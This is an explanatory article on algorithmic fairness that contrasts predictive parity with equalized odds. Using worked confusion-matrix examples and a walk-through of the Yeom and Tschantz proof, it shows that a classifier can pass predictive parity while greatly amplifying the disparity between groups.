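# Predictive parity versus equalized odds: how a classifier can pass a fairness test and still magnify the disparity between groups

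## The two tests and the quantities they compare

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, usually based on patterns in past data. Courts, lenders and universities use classifiers to predict outcomes such as whether a defendant will reoffend or whether an applicant will finish a degree. Computer scientists and statisticians have proposed many tests for whether such predictions discriminate against a group, and most of them compare a rate of success or failure across groups.

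Predictive parity and equalized odds are two of the best-known fairness tests. Predictive parity requires a prediction to be equally reliable for every group. If 80% of the women a university predicts will graduate do so, then 80% of the men it predicts will graduate must do so too. Equalized odds instead compares the predictions made for people with the same outcome. Among people who graduate, women and men must have had the same chance of being predicted to graduate, and the same must be true among people who do not graduate.

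A classifier can pass one of the two tests, predictive parity and equalized odds, and fail the other, although both sound like plain fairness and are easy to confuse. The tests also differ greatly in how wide a gap between groups they permit. In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, Yeom and Tschantz (2021) proved that predictive parity sets no limit on how far a classifier can magnify a difference between groups, which they counted as a reason to prefer equalized odds. Their argument uses only a few quantities, all of which come from one small table.

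### Predictions against outcomes

A hypothetical university wants to predict which students will graduate within six years, an example Yeom and Tschantz also use. It tests a classifier on the records of 1,800 former students, 900 in group 0 and 900 in group 1. Z is the student's group. The recorded outcome, Y, is 1 if the student graduated within six years and 0 otherwise. The prediction, Ŷ ("Y-hat"), is 1 if the classifier predicts that the student will do so and 0 otherwise. A student is "selected" if the prediction is 1. Selection is good for the student here, since an admissions office might use it to offer places. The arithmetic is the same when selection is bad for the person, as when a court's classifier predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

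Comparing predictions with outcomes puts every student in one of four cells. A true positive (TP) is a student the classifier selected who graduated, and a false positive (FP) is one it selected who did not. A false negative (FN) is a student it passed over who graduated, and a true negative (TN) is one it passed over who did not. Statisticians call the table of these four cells a confusion matrix, and it yields six measures for each group.

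| Measure | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | share of the group that graduated |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | share of the group that the classifier selected |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | share of selected students who graduated |
| False omission rate (FOR) | FN / (FN + TN) | share of unselected students who graduated |
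| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | share of graduates whom the classifier selected |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | share of non-graduates whom the classifier selected |

The base rate is a property of the students and does not depend on the classifier. PPV and FOR measure how often students with a given prediction have the positive outcome, whereas TPR and FPR measure how often students with a given outcome receive a positive prediction. Each of these rates also has a complement that carries no new information. For example, the false negative rate is 1 − TPR, so requiring equal false negative rates is the same as requiring equal true positive rates. Some fairness tests that are listed separately are therefore equivalent.

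Suppose 360 of the 900 students in group 0 graduated, and 540 of the 900 in group 1 did. The base rates are then p0 = 40% and p1 = 60%, and the base-rate gap is 20 percentage points.

Classifier A has a PPV of 0.8 and an FOR of 0.2 in both groups. These values and the base rate determine how many students it selects from each group. If it selects s of the 900 students in group 0, there are 0.8s graduates among those it selects and 0.2(900 − s) among those it leaves out. These must add up to the group's 360 graduates, so s = 300. The same equation with group 1's 540 graduates gives s = 600.

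| Classifier A | Group 0: graduated | Group 0: did not | Group 0: total | Group 1: graduated | Group 1: did not | Group 1: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 240 | 60 | 300 | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Not selected | 120 | 480 | 600 | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 360 | 540 | 900 | 540 | 360 | 900 |

Classifier B has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. In group 0 it selects 0.8 × 360 = 288 of the graduates and 0.2 × 540 = 108 of the others, for a total of 396 students. In group 1 it selects 432 graduates and 72 others, for a total of 504.

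| Classifier B | Group 0: graduated | Group 0: did not | Group 0: total | Group 1: graduated | Group 1: did not | Group 1: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 288 | 108 | 396 | 432 | 72 | 504 |
| Not selected | 72 | 432 | 504 | 108 | 288 | 396 |
| Total | 360 | 540 | 900 | 540 | 360 | 900 |

The rates for the two classifiers, side by side:

| | A, group 0 | A, group 1 | B, group 0 | B, group 1 |
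|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 33.3% | 66.7% | 44% | 56% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 72.7% | 85.7% |
| FOR | 20% | 20% | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| TPR | 66.7% | 88.9% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 11.1% | 33.3% | 20% | 20% |

Classifier A passes predictive parity and fails equalized odds. An admissions officer can rely on its predictions equally for both groups, but students with the same eventual outcome have different chances of a favourable prediction depending on their group. A student who will graduate has a two-in-three chance in group 0 and an almost nine-in-ten chance in group 1. Among students who will not graduate, those in group 1 are three times as likely to get a favourable prediction as those in group 0.

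Classifier B passes equalized odds but fails predictive parity. Future graduates have the same chance of selection in either group, and so do future non-graduates. But a selected student from group 1 is more likely to graduate than a selected student from group 0, so the officer now has reason to look at the group as well as the prediction.

Classifiers A and B are equally accurate, each classifying 720 of the 900 students in each group correctly. Their tables for the two groups combined are also identical, with 720 true positives, 180 false positives, 180 false negatives and 720 true negatives. They differ only in how each type of error is divided between the groups. In group 0, classifier A misses 120 graduates and wrongly selects 60 other students; in group 1, it misses 60 graduates and wrongly selects 120 others.

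### The formal definitions

Yeom and Tschantz define both tests as equations between conditional probabilities. A classifier passes predictive parity if, for all values y and ŷ,

Pr[Y=y | Ŷ=ŷ, Z=0] = Pr[Y=y | Ŷ=ŷ, Z=1].

It passes equalized odds if, for all values y and ŷ,

Pr[Ŷ=ŷ | Y=y, Z=0] = Pr[Ŷ=ŷ | Y=y, Z=1].

The vertical bar means "given that". The two definitions are the same except that Y and Ŷ are swapped. For a yes-or-no classifier, each definition gives four equations, two of which are redundant because the probabilities of the two possible results add up to one. Predictive parity therefore reduces to equal PPV and equal FOR, and equalized odds to equal TPR and equal FPR.

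Predictive parity in this full form is also called "sufficiency," meaning that once the prediction is known, a person's group adds no information about the outcome. Equalized odds is also called "separation," meaning that once the outcome is known, the group adds no information about the prediction.

The probabilities are defined over random draws from a population and any randomness in the classifier, so a data set only yields estimates of them. Exact equality almost never occurs in practice. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the largest gap between any two groups, and notes that practitioners commonly call a classifier fair enough if the gap is below a tolerance they choose. The definitions do not specify this tolerance.

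A perfect classifier, which selects all the graduates and nobody else, passes both predictive parity and equalized odds. It selects 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, so it fails demographic parity, a simpler test that requires equal selection rates and ignores outcomes. A classifier that flips a fair coin selects half of the graduates and half of the non-graduates in each group, so it passes equalized odds even though its predictions contain no information about the students. It fails predictive parity, because 40% of the students it selects from group 0 graduate, compared with 60% of those from group 1. Equalized odds therefore requires error rates to be equal across groups but doesn't limit how high they are.

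### Versions that share a name

"Predictive parity" also has a weaker meaning, which causes much confusion. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers a risk score and a threshold above which a defendant counts as high-risk. Her predictive parity requires only that high-risk defendants reoffend at the same rate in each group, which is equal PPV. Yeom and Tschantz credit their definition to her, but theirs also requires equal FOR, a condition on the defendants below the threshold. An earlier version of their paper, *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018), said that predictive parity "roughly corresponds" to equal predictive values, which understates the difference.

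Suppose that a third classifier at the university selects 300 students from each group, and that 240 of the 300 graduate in each group. Its selection rates are equal, and its PPV is 0.8 in both groups, so it passes the weaker test. But of the 600 students it rejects in each group, 120 graduate in group 0 and 300 in group 1, so the FOR is 20% in group 0 and 50% in group 1. A rejection is therefore fairly good evidence that a student in group 0 will not graduate, while a rejected student in group 1 is as likely to graduate as not.

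Many classifiers first produce a score, usually an estimated probability, and then apply a threshold to turn it into a yes or a no. The usual test for scores is calibration, which also has two meanings. Chouldechova calls a score well-calibrated if each value goes with the same outcome rate in every group. The value need not equal that rate, so a score from 1 to 10 can satisfy her definition if, for example, people who score 7 have the same outcome rate in every group. Yeom and Tschantz also require the value to equal the rate, so among people with a score of 0.7, the share with the positive outcome must be 0.7 in every group. This stronger condition is called calibration within groups.

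| Condition | Chouldechova's name | Yeom and Tschantz's name |
|---|---|---|
| Equal PPV | predictive parity | none |
| Equal PPV and equal FOR | calibration of a two-valued score | predictive parity |
| Each score value goes with one outcome rate in all groups | calibration | predictive parity, applied to a score |
| Each score value s goes with an outcome rate of exactly s in all groups | none | calibration |

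If the classifier's output takes only two values, each row of the table implies the rows above it. Calibration within groups implies that a score means the same thing in every group, which for a two-valued score is equivalent to equal PPV and equal FOR. The two middle rows are therefore the same condition, but none of the other implications holds in reverse. The students whom the third classifier left out show that equal PPV does not imply equal FOR. A score can also mean the same thing in every group without being calibrated within groups. Suppose classifier A outputs numbers instead of yes and no. If it outputs 0.8 and 0.2, it is calibrated within groups. If it outputs 0.9 and 0.1, each number still means the same thing in both groups, but neither matches the actual proportion of positives among the people given that score. If it outputs 1 and 0, it is calibrated within groups only if it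 never makes a mistake.

Chouldechova points out that a well-calibrated score with many possible values can still give unequal PPV across groups once someone sets a threshold, because the people above the threshold may have higher scores on average in one group than in the other.

Equalized odds also has weaker versions. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPR, and predictive equality only equal FPR. Chouldechova's "error rate balance" requires equal false positive and false negative rates at a given threshold, which is equivalent to equalized odds for a yes-or-no classifier.

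### More than two categories

Many decisions have more than two possible results. A lender may sort applicants into credit tiers, and a hospital may sort patients by urgency. The equations above cover such cases, since y and ŷ can range over any number of categories. Auditors have often preferred to ask yes-or-no questions instead, comparing each category with all the rest. Grazioso and colleagues objected in November 2026 that this lumps the remaining categories together and can hide which wrong category people end up in.

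Equalized odds applies unchanged to several categories. For every true category and every predicted category, the probability of the prediction given the truth must be equal across groups. Some earlier researchers compared only the correct predictions in each category and called that equalized odds. Grazioso and colleagues call it "diagonal equality" and show that it is weaker. Equality of all the individual error rates, however, is enough for the full test. Within each true category, the probabilities of all possible predictions sum to one, so if every kind of error is equally common in each group, correct predictions must be too.

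Their multi-class version of predictive parity requires that, for each category, the proportion of people assigned to it who truly belong there be the same in every group. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means equal PPV and equal FOR across groups, which is stronger than Chouldechova's definition and identical to Yeom and Tschantz's. With three or more categories, it is weaker than Yeom and Tschantz's definition because it does not compare the true categories of the people whom the classifier misplaces.

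A hospital classifier might label patients "urgent", "soon" or "routine". In each of two groups, 80% of the patients labeled "routine" are routine cases. The other 20% should have been seen soon in the first group and needed urgent care in the second. If the labels "urgent" and "soon" are equally reliable in both groups, the classifier passes the multi-class test of Grazioso and colleagues but fails the definition of Yeom and Tschantz. If the choice were only about patient safety, I would say it should fail, because a wrong "routine" is much more dangerous in the second group.

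### Output disparity and disparity amplification

None of the rates that the two tests compare is the selection rate, although the selection rate decides how many people in each group get the loan, the place or the prison term. Yeom and Tschantz measure the gap between groups by the output disparity. For a yes-or-no classifier this is the difference between the groups' selection rates: 33.3 percentage points for classifier A and 12 for classifier B. For several categories they use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

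½ Σ |Pr[Ŷ=ŷ | Z=0] − Pr[Ŷ=ŷ | Z=1]|, summed over all predictions ŷ.

If a hospital labels 50% of one group "urgent", 30% "soon" and 20% "routine", and the shares for another group are 20%, 30% and 50%, the distance is ½(30 + 0 + 30) = 30 points. That is the smallest share of one group's labels that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

Under US disparate-impact law, a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful if it does unjustified and disproportionate harm to a group. This law also starts from selection rates. Hiring guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law and revoked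 the presidential approval of some regulations, but it left the statutes in place.

Classifier A fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.5, and classifier B narrowly fails it at 0.79. A perfect classifier would have a ratio of 0.67, worse than B's. A gap in selection rates may simply reflect a gap in what the classifier is meant to predict, so Yeom and Tschantz don't treat every output disparity as a problem. They compare it with the groups' disparity in that target, the true characteristic Y′. The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for Y′, as when re-arrest stands in for reoffending. A classifier exhibits disparity amplification if its output disparity is larger than the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Y′.

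Suppose that graduation within six years is what the university cares about, so that Y′ = Y. The disparity in the true characteristic is then the base-rate gap of 20 points. Classifier A amplifies it to 33.3 points, the perfect classifier reproduces it, and classifier B shrinks it to 12. If instead the groups were actually equally likely to succeed, and the gap in the records came from somewhere else, any output disparity would be amplification, including those of A and B.

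Auditors can seldom measure disparity amplification, because Y′ usually can't be observed. Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge this and claim only that the criterion helps determine which measurable test suits which assumption about the data. The criterion is also narrow, because the distance ignores which group has the higher rate. A classifier that selected 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, the reverse of their graduation rates, would not count as amplifying the disparity.

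### Where the tests come from

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced equalized odds in 2016, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A year later, Chouldechova gave predictive parity its usual formal statement in response to a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. The ideas behind both tests are much older and come from educational testing, where psychologists had long asked whether an admissions test predicts grades equally well for different groups. Chouldechova notes that calibration is one of that field's accepted standards, and that a test that meets it is considered free from predictive bias.

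In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington wrote several competing ideas of a fair test as equations between correlations. Two of them are close precursors of predictive parity and equalized odds. The first requires the outcome to be unrelated to group once the test score is known, so the correlation between score and group must equal the correlation between outcome and group divided by the correlation between score and outcome. The second requires the score to be unrelated to group once the outcome is known, which replaces the division with multiplication. Because no real test predicts perfectly, the correlation between score and outcome is below one, so dividing by it enlarges the gap between groups and multiplying by it shrinks the gap.

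The university's numbers fit Darlington's equations exactly. Each group contains half of the 1,800 students, half of all students graduated, and each classifier selects half, so every correlation equals a difference between two rates. The correlation between outcome and group is 0.2, and the correlation between prediction and outcome is 0.6 for both classifiers. Dividing 0.2 by 0.6 gives 0.333, the output disparity of classifier A, and multiplying them gives 0.12, the output disparity of classifier B.

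## The proof that an almost maximally disparate classifier can pass predictive parity

The university's base-rate gap of 20 points divided by classifier A's output disparity of 33.3 points is 0.6, which equals the classifier's PPV of 0.8 minus its FOR of 0.2. The same relation holds for every yes-or-no classifier that passes predictive parity, and much of what Yeom and Tschantz proved about the test follows from it.

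### How the disparity depends on PPV and FOR

Take any classifier that passes. Let v be the PPV and w the FOR, which are the same in both groups, and let r0 and r1 be the groups' selection rates. As in the calculation for classifier A, the positive cases among the people selected and those among the rest must add up to each group's base rate:

p0 = r0·v + (1 − r0)·w

p1 = r1·v + (1 − r1)·w

Each base rate is thus a weighted average of v and w, with the selection rate as the weight. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, start from the same equation to work out which pairs of PPV and FOR a classifier can reach. Subtracting the first line from the second gives p1 − p0 = (r1 − r0)(v − w), and therefore

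r1 − r0 = (p1 − p0) / (v − w).

In words, the output disparity equals the base-rate gap divided by the difference between PPV (v) and FOR (w). The formula assumes that v is larger than w, meaning that selected people have the positive outcome more often than the rest. If v is smaller, the classifier's labels are reversed, and the formula applies once they are swapped.

Since v and w are proportions, v − w is at most 1, and the disparity is never smaller than the base-rate gap. It equals the gap only when v = 1 and w = 0, which describes a perfect classifier. Yeom and Tschantz prove the same floor for any number of categories. If a classifier passes, everyone with a given prediction has the same outcome probabilities regardless of group, so two groups can differ in their outcomes only because they receive the predictions in different proportions. A given gap in outcomes then needs at least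 as large a gap in predictions. (Equalized odds yields the mirror image, a cap in place of a floor.)

The test sets no useful upper limit on the disparity. Each group's base rate is a weighted average of v and w, so if both groups receive both predictions, v must be above the higher base rate and w below the lower one. This makes v − w larger than the gap between the base rates and keeps the disparity below 100 points, but no classifier could exceed 100 points anyway. As v approaches the higher base rate and w approaches the lower one, the disparity approaches 100 points.

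For the university, with base rates of 40% and 60%, the formula gives:

| PPV (v) | FOR (w) | v − w | Selection rate, group 0 | Selection rate, group 1 | Output disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25 points |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33 points |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 67 points |
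| 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4.5% | 95.5% | 91 points |

Every row passes predictive parity exactly. The first row is the perfect classifier, and Grazioso and colleagues call the test "conservative" because this classifier always passes. In each row v and w add up to 1, so the classifier is equally accurate in both groups, with accuracy v. The last classifier is right 61% of the time, compared with 60% for predicting that everyone in group 1 will graduate and nobody in group 0 will.

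Less informative classifiers therefore amplify the disparity more. In the last row, people with a favourable prediction have a 61% chance of graduating, and people with an unfavourable one have a 39% chance. Because these chances differ by only 22 points, the groups' graduation rates can differ by 20 points only if nearly everyone in group 1 gets the favourable prediction and nearly everyone in group 0 gets the unfavourable one. With a perfect classifier, the chances are 100% and 0%, so a 20-point difference in the rate of favourable predictions is enough.

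An auditor who has found that PPV (v) and FOR (w) are equal across groups can thus calculate the amplification without looking at the selection rates. The disparity is 1/(v − w) times the base-rate gap, or 2.5 times the gap for a classifier with a PPV of 0.7 and an FOR of 0.3. This counts as disparity amplification if the recorded outcomes are trustworthy.

Predictive parity can force a classifier to amplify the disparity between groups when the recorded outcomes are inaccurate. If two groups of defendants reoffend equally often but police re-arrest more members of one, a classifier that passes predictive parity on the re-arrest records must select the groups at rates at least as far apart as their re-arrest rates. Even a classifier that predicts re-arrest perfectly would select one group more often than the other, although both reoffend equally often.

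If the base rates are equal, the product (r1 − r0)(v − w) is zero, so either the selection rates are equal or v equals w. If v equals w, selected people have the positive outcome exactly as often as unselected people, so the prediction carries no information, but the classifier still passes. For example, if half of each group graduated, a lottery that picked 95% of group 1 and 5% of group 0 at random would have a PPV and an FOR of 50% in both groups. Its output disparity would be 90 points, even though both groups graduated at the same rate.

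### Equal PPV alone

The formula needs both halves of predictive parity, but many researchers test only the first. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022), for example, presents an algorithm that enforces only that half. If the FOR may differ between groups, the two base-rate equations need not share the same w, and subtracting one from the other does not determine the difference between the groups' selection rates.

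Predictive parity therefore sets no lower or upper limit on output disparity. The classifier in the previous section that selected 300 students from each group had equal PPVs and no output disparity, despite the 20-point gap in graduation rates. But a university could also select all 900 students in group 1, of whom 60% graduate, and ten students in group 0, of whom six graduate. The PPV would be 60% in both groups, and the output disparity would be almost 99 points.

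A classifier can pass predictive parity even if it flags the group with the lower base rate far more often. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, imagine a system that flags students at risk of dropping out, in a course where 25% of men and 50% of women drop out. If it flags all the men and only a few women, chosen so that 25% of the flagged women drop out, its PPV is 25% for both sexes. All the men would get extra help, but most of the women who needed it would get none. Kizilcec and Lee conclude that predictive parity offers only a weak guarantee of fairness.

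With 100 men and 80 women, the system might flag four women, one of whom drops out. Of the 76 women it does not flag, 39 drop out, or 51%. A flagged woman is therefore less likely to drop out than an unflagged one, and anyone who checked the FOR would notice that something was wrong. But checking only that the FOR is equal across groups would not be enough. A system with a PPV of 24% and an FOR of 51% for both sexes would flag 96% of the men and 4% of the women, and it would pass predictive parity in full. An auditor would also have to check that v is larger than w. This would exclude systems that flag the people less likely to drop out, but it would not exclude any row of the table above.

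### The theorem and its proof

Yeom and Tschantz prove the general result for an outcome with any finite number of possible values, provided that each value has a positive probability in each group. For every sufficiently small positive number ε, they construct a classifier that passes predictive parity and has an output disparity of 1 − ε.

The idea is to let the classifier output the person's group. Everyone in group 1 would get the prediction 1 and everyone in group 0 the prediction 0, for a disparity of 100 points. That exact version runs into a difficulty with empty categories, so the classifier must occasionally output the other value. Yeom and Tschantz let this happen with probability ε/2 in each group:

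r0 = ε/2 and r1 = 1 − ε/2.

The output disparity is r1 − r0 = 1 − ε, as the theorem requires. It remains to show that a classifier with these selection rates can have the same PPV and the same FOR in both groups.

For a yes-or-no outcome, putting the selection rates into the two base-rate equations gives

p0 = (ε/2)·v + (1 − ε/2)·w

p1 = (1 − ε/2)·v + (ε/2)·w.

The base rates are fixed facts about the groups, so v and w are the only unknowns. Adding the equations shows that v + w = p0 + p1. Subtracting them shows that v − w = (p1 − p0)/(1 − ε). Together these give

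v = p1 + d and w = p0 − d, where d = ε(p1 − p0) / (2(1 − ε)).

So v lies slightly above the higher base rate and w slightly below the lower one, by the same small amount d.

These solutions must be probabilities, so v cannot exceed 1 and w cannot be negative. As ε shrinks, d shrinks to zero. Since p1 is below 1 and p0 is above 0 by assumption, a small enough ε keeps both v and w within bounds, which is why the theorem requires a "sufficiently small" ε. If an outcome has more than two values, the same pair of equations holds for each value. The solutions for a given prediction add up to one across the values, and because there are finitely many values, some ε is small enough for all of them.

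The proof needs the assumption that every outcome occurs in every group. Suppose that nobody in group 0 graduates but someone in group 1 does. Any classifier that gives both predictions to both groups then has a PPV and an FOR of zero in group 0. Predictive parity would require both to be zero in group 1 as well, which is impossible because someone there graduates.

The last step turns the values of v and w into a rule for making predictions. By Bayes' theorem, which reverses the direction of a conditional probability, the classifier must select people in group z with the following probabilities:

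- v·rz / pz, if the person has the positive outcome
- (1 − v)·rz / (1 − pz), if the person does not.

Positive cases make up a share pz of the group, so the rule selects a share v·rz of the group from among them, and it selects a share (1 − v)·rz from among the negative cases. In total it selects a share rz, as planned, and a fraction v of those people have the positive outcome. Neither selection probability can exceed 1, because pz is the sum of v·rz and the share of the group made up of positive cases that the classifier leaves out, so it cannot be smaller than v·rz. The same argument applies to the negative cases.

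With the university's base rates, ε can be as large as 0.8. At that value, the construction selects 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, with v = 1 and w = 0, and produces the perfect classifier. At ε = 2/3, it produces a classifier with the same rates as classifier A. The same construction can therefore produce a perfect classifier, a decent one and one that selects people almost entirely by group, and predictive parity does not distinguish between them.

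### A worked example with ε = 0.1

If ε is 0.1, the classifier selects 5% of group 0 and 95% of group 1. The correction d is 0.1 × 0.2 / 1.8, or about 0.011. This gives v ≈ 0.611 and w ≈ 0.389, or exactly 11/18 and 7/18. With 1,800 students in each group, twice as many as before, all the cells are whole numbers:

| ε = 0.1 | Group 0: graduated | Group 0: did not | Group 0: total | Group 1: graduated | Group 1: did not | Group 1: total |
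|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 55 | 35 | 90 | 1,045 | 665 | 1,710 |
| Not selected | 665 | 1,045 | 1,710 | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Total | 720 | 1,080 | 1,800 | 1,080 | 720 | 1,800 |

Among selected students, 55 of 90 graduate in group 0 and 1,045 of 1,710 graduate in group 1, which is 61.1% in both cases. Among the students left out, 38.9% graduate in each group. These figures alone show no difference between the groups.

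The other rates differ greatly between the groups. The TPR is 7.6% in group 0 (55 of 720) and 96.8% in group 1 (1,045 of 1,080). The FPR is 3.2% in group 0 (35 of 1,080) and 92.4% in group 1 (665 of 720). A student in group 1 who will not graduate is about 12 times as likely to be selected as a student in group 0 who will graduate. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.05, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

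Calibration within groups, a stricter test, would rule this classifier out, since it outputs 1 and 0 and makes mistakes.

### Empty categories and vacuous passes

The construction fails at ε = 0 because the classifier would select nobody in group 0, making that group's PPV zero divided by zero. The FOR of group 1 would also be zero divided by zero, so Yeom and Tschantz's test could not compare the groups. With any positive ε, however small, every PPV and FOR is defined and the classifier passes.

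Other definitions treat the empty case differently. Benger and Ligett point out that sufficiency, defined as an independence condition, concerns only combinations of prediction and group that occur. Under that definition, a classifier that just outputs each person's group passes, with an output disparity of 100 points. They call such passes degenerate and leave them out of their main analysis. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, make a similar distinction, calling a classifier "trivial" on a group if it gives the whole group the same prediction.

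Scores can also pass predictive parity vacuously. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender's algorithm that estimates the risk of default. It gives every man a score below one half and every woman a score of one half or more. Predictive parity for scores compares men and women who have the same score, and here there are none, so the algorithm passes whatever the actual default rates are, even if women are the safer borrowers. Such a separation can arise without bad intentions, because, as the paper notes, recalibrating each group's scores separately can leave the groups with no scores in common.

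They amend the definition to exclude the lender's algorithm. Besides equal outcome rates at equal scores, they require that a person with a higher score never belong to a category with a lower outcome rate than that of a lower-scoring person in the other group. This excludes the lender's algorithm if women in fact default less often than men. It does not exclude the theorem's classifiers, because their higher scores go with higher outcome rates. For example, the classifier with ε = 0.1 gives both predictions to both groups, and the students it selects graduate more often than those it doesn't, whichever groups are compared.

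Banning empty categories also leaves a statistical problem, because PPV is hard to estimate from a nearly empty category. The PPV of group 0 in the table is calculated from 90 students. If the data were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. At ε = 0.01, the classifier would select nine students from group 0, and the margin would be roughly 30 points, so an auditor could hardly tell equal PPVs from very unequal ones. More extreme disparity therefore makes it harder to tell from a finite data set whether the classifier passes.

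### Whether a real model could behave this way

The proof's obvious weak point is that its rule depends on who will graduate. It selects graduates in group 0 with a probability of 7.6% and other students in group 0 with a probability of 3.2%. A real model has to make its prediction years before the outcome, using features such as school grades and test scores. Yeom and Tschantz hardly use the features in their analysis. Their theorem establishes that a certain pattern of predictions and outcomes would pass, but leaves open whether any model could produce it.

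However, the features need only modest predictive power to produce this pattern. With ε = 0.1, the classifier has to find 90 students in group 0 who graduate at a rate of 61% rather than the usual 40%, and 90 students in group 1 who graduate at a rate of 39% rather than 60%. It predicts that everyone else in group 0 will not graduate and that everyone else in group 1 will.

Benger and Ligett give exact conditions. They consider a classifier that receives a person's group and a score calibrated within groups, and that may make some choices at random. The PPV in a group is then the average score of the people selected, so it cannot exceed the group's highest score. Likewise, the FOR cannot be lower than the group's lowest score. But in both groups, the PPV v must be above the higher base rate and the FOR w must be below the lower one. At the university, therefore, some students in group 0 must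 have a score above 60%, group 1's base rate, and some students in group 1 must have a score below 40%, group 0's base rate.

If the features are too weak for that, only degenerate classifiers pass predictive parity. Suppose the features divide group 0 into students with a 30% chance of graduating and students with a 50% chance. Then no selection from group 0 could have a PPV above 50%, but the shared PPV would have to be above 60%.

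When the conditions do hold, a classifier can pass with nearly maximal disparity by selecting only a very small number of students from group 0, with an average score just above 60%, and rejecting only a very small number from group 1, with an average score just below 40%. Removing these exceptions barely changes the graduation rate of the rest of each group, and with the right numbers the PPVs and FORs match exactly. The fewer the exceptions, the closer the disparity comes to 100 points. So if any non-degenerate classifier based on the group and the score can pass, an almost maximally disparate one can too.

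As an illustration, suppose that the features sort the students into three bands:

| Chance of graduating | Students in group 0 | Students in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300 | 900 |
| 50% | 600 | 600 |
| 20% | 900 | 300 |

These figures again give base rates of 40% and 60%. Without using any student's outcome, a classifier could select 150 students at random from the top band of group 0 and 150 from the middle band. On average, 195 of these 300 students graduate (65%), as do 525 of the 1,500 it leaves out (35%). In group 1, it could leave out 150 students at random from the bottom band and 150 from the middle band, and select the other 1,500. On average, 105 of those left out (35%) and 975 of those selected (65%) graduate. The classifier therefore passes predictive parity while selecting 16.7% of group 0 and 83.3% of group 1.

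The classifier in the proof uses each student's group. If the groups are equally large, someone who saw only the predictions of the classifier with ε = 0.1 could guess a student's group correctly 95% of the time. A model can make such predictions only if its inputs include the group or features that reveal it. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, derive a general limit from this using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. If the features reveal less about a person's group than the outcome does, no classifier based on those features alone can pass predictive parity.

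Predictions cannot contain more information about the group than the features they are computed from. If a classifier passes predictive parity, the outcome adds no information about the group once the prediction is known, so the outcome cannot contain more of that information than the predictions do. The features must therefore contain at least as much information about the group as the outcome.

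At the university this minimum is tiny, because the outcome reveals only about 0.03 bits about a student's group, out of a possible 1 bit. The predictions of the classifier with ε = 0.1 reveal about 0.71 bits, so a model without access to the group would need features that reveal at least that much. If the features were distributed similarly in the two groups, the model could not make these predictions, but the features would then limit the disparity and predictive parity would add no limit of its own. Deleting the group from the inputs may not prevent the disparity, because a model can reconstruct a protected attribute from several features that are each only slightly correlated with it, as Kizilcec and Lee note.

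### Accurate and ordinarily trained models

Training a model for accuracy would not favor a classifier like the one in the three-band example, which passes over 150 students in group 0 with an 80% chance of graduating and selects 150 students in group 1 with a 20% chance. Swapping these two sets would add 90 graduates to those selected. Someone would have to build such a classifier on purpose, perhaps to exclude a group while passing an audit. The theorem shows that predictive parity would not stop them. It does not show that ordinary training leads to such classifiers, and Yeom and Tschantz do not claim that it does.

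According to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), machine-learning models typically satisfy sufficiency by default, which helps to explain why sufficiency is the most widely used idea of algorithmic fairness. Such a model passes because it fits the outcomes well, and high accuracy then limits the disparity. If a passing classifier is equally accurate in both groups, the disparity is the base-rate gap divided by 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the university's 20-point gap in base rates becomes a 25-point disparity.

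But the features limit how accurate a classifier can be, and the most accurate one may still amplify the disparity a great deal. With the three bands, no classifier can be right more than 70% of the time. To reach 70%, it must select the whole top band and none of the bottom band, but it can select any part of the middle band, where every prediction has a 50% chance of being right. The only division of the middle band that also satisfies predictive parity is to select 150 of the 600 students in group 0 and 450 of the 600 in group 1. The PPV is then 70%, the FOR is 30%, and the output disparity is 50 points, two and a half times the gap in graduation rates. By Benger and Ligett's formula for the reachable pairs of PPV and FOR, v − w cannot exceed 0.4 with these bands. So 50 points is also the smallest disparity with which any non-degenerate classifier could pass, and it arises here without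 anyone trying to disadvantage group 0.

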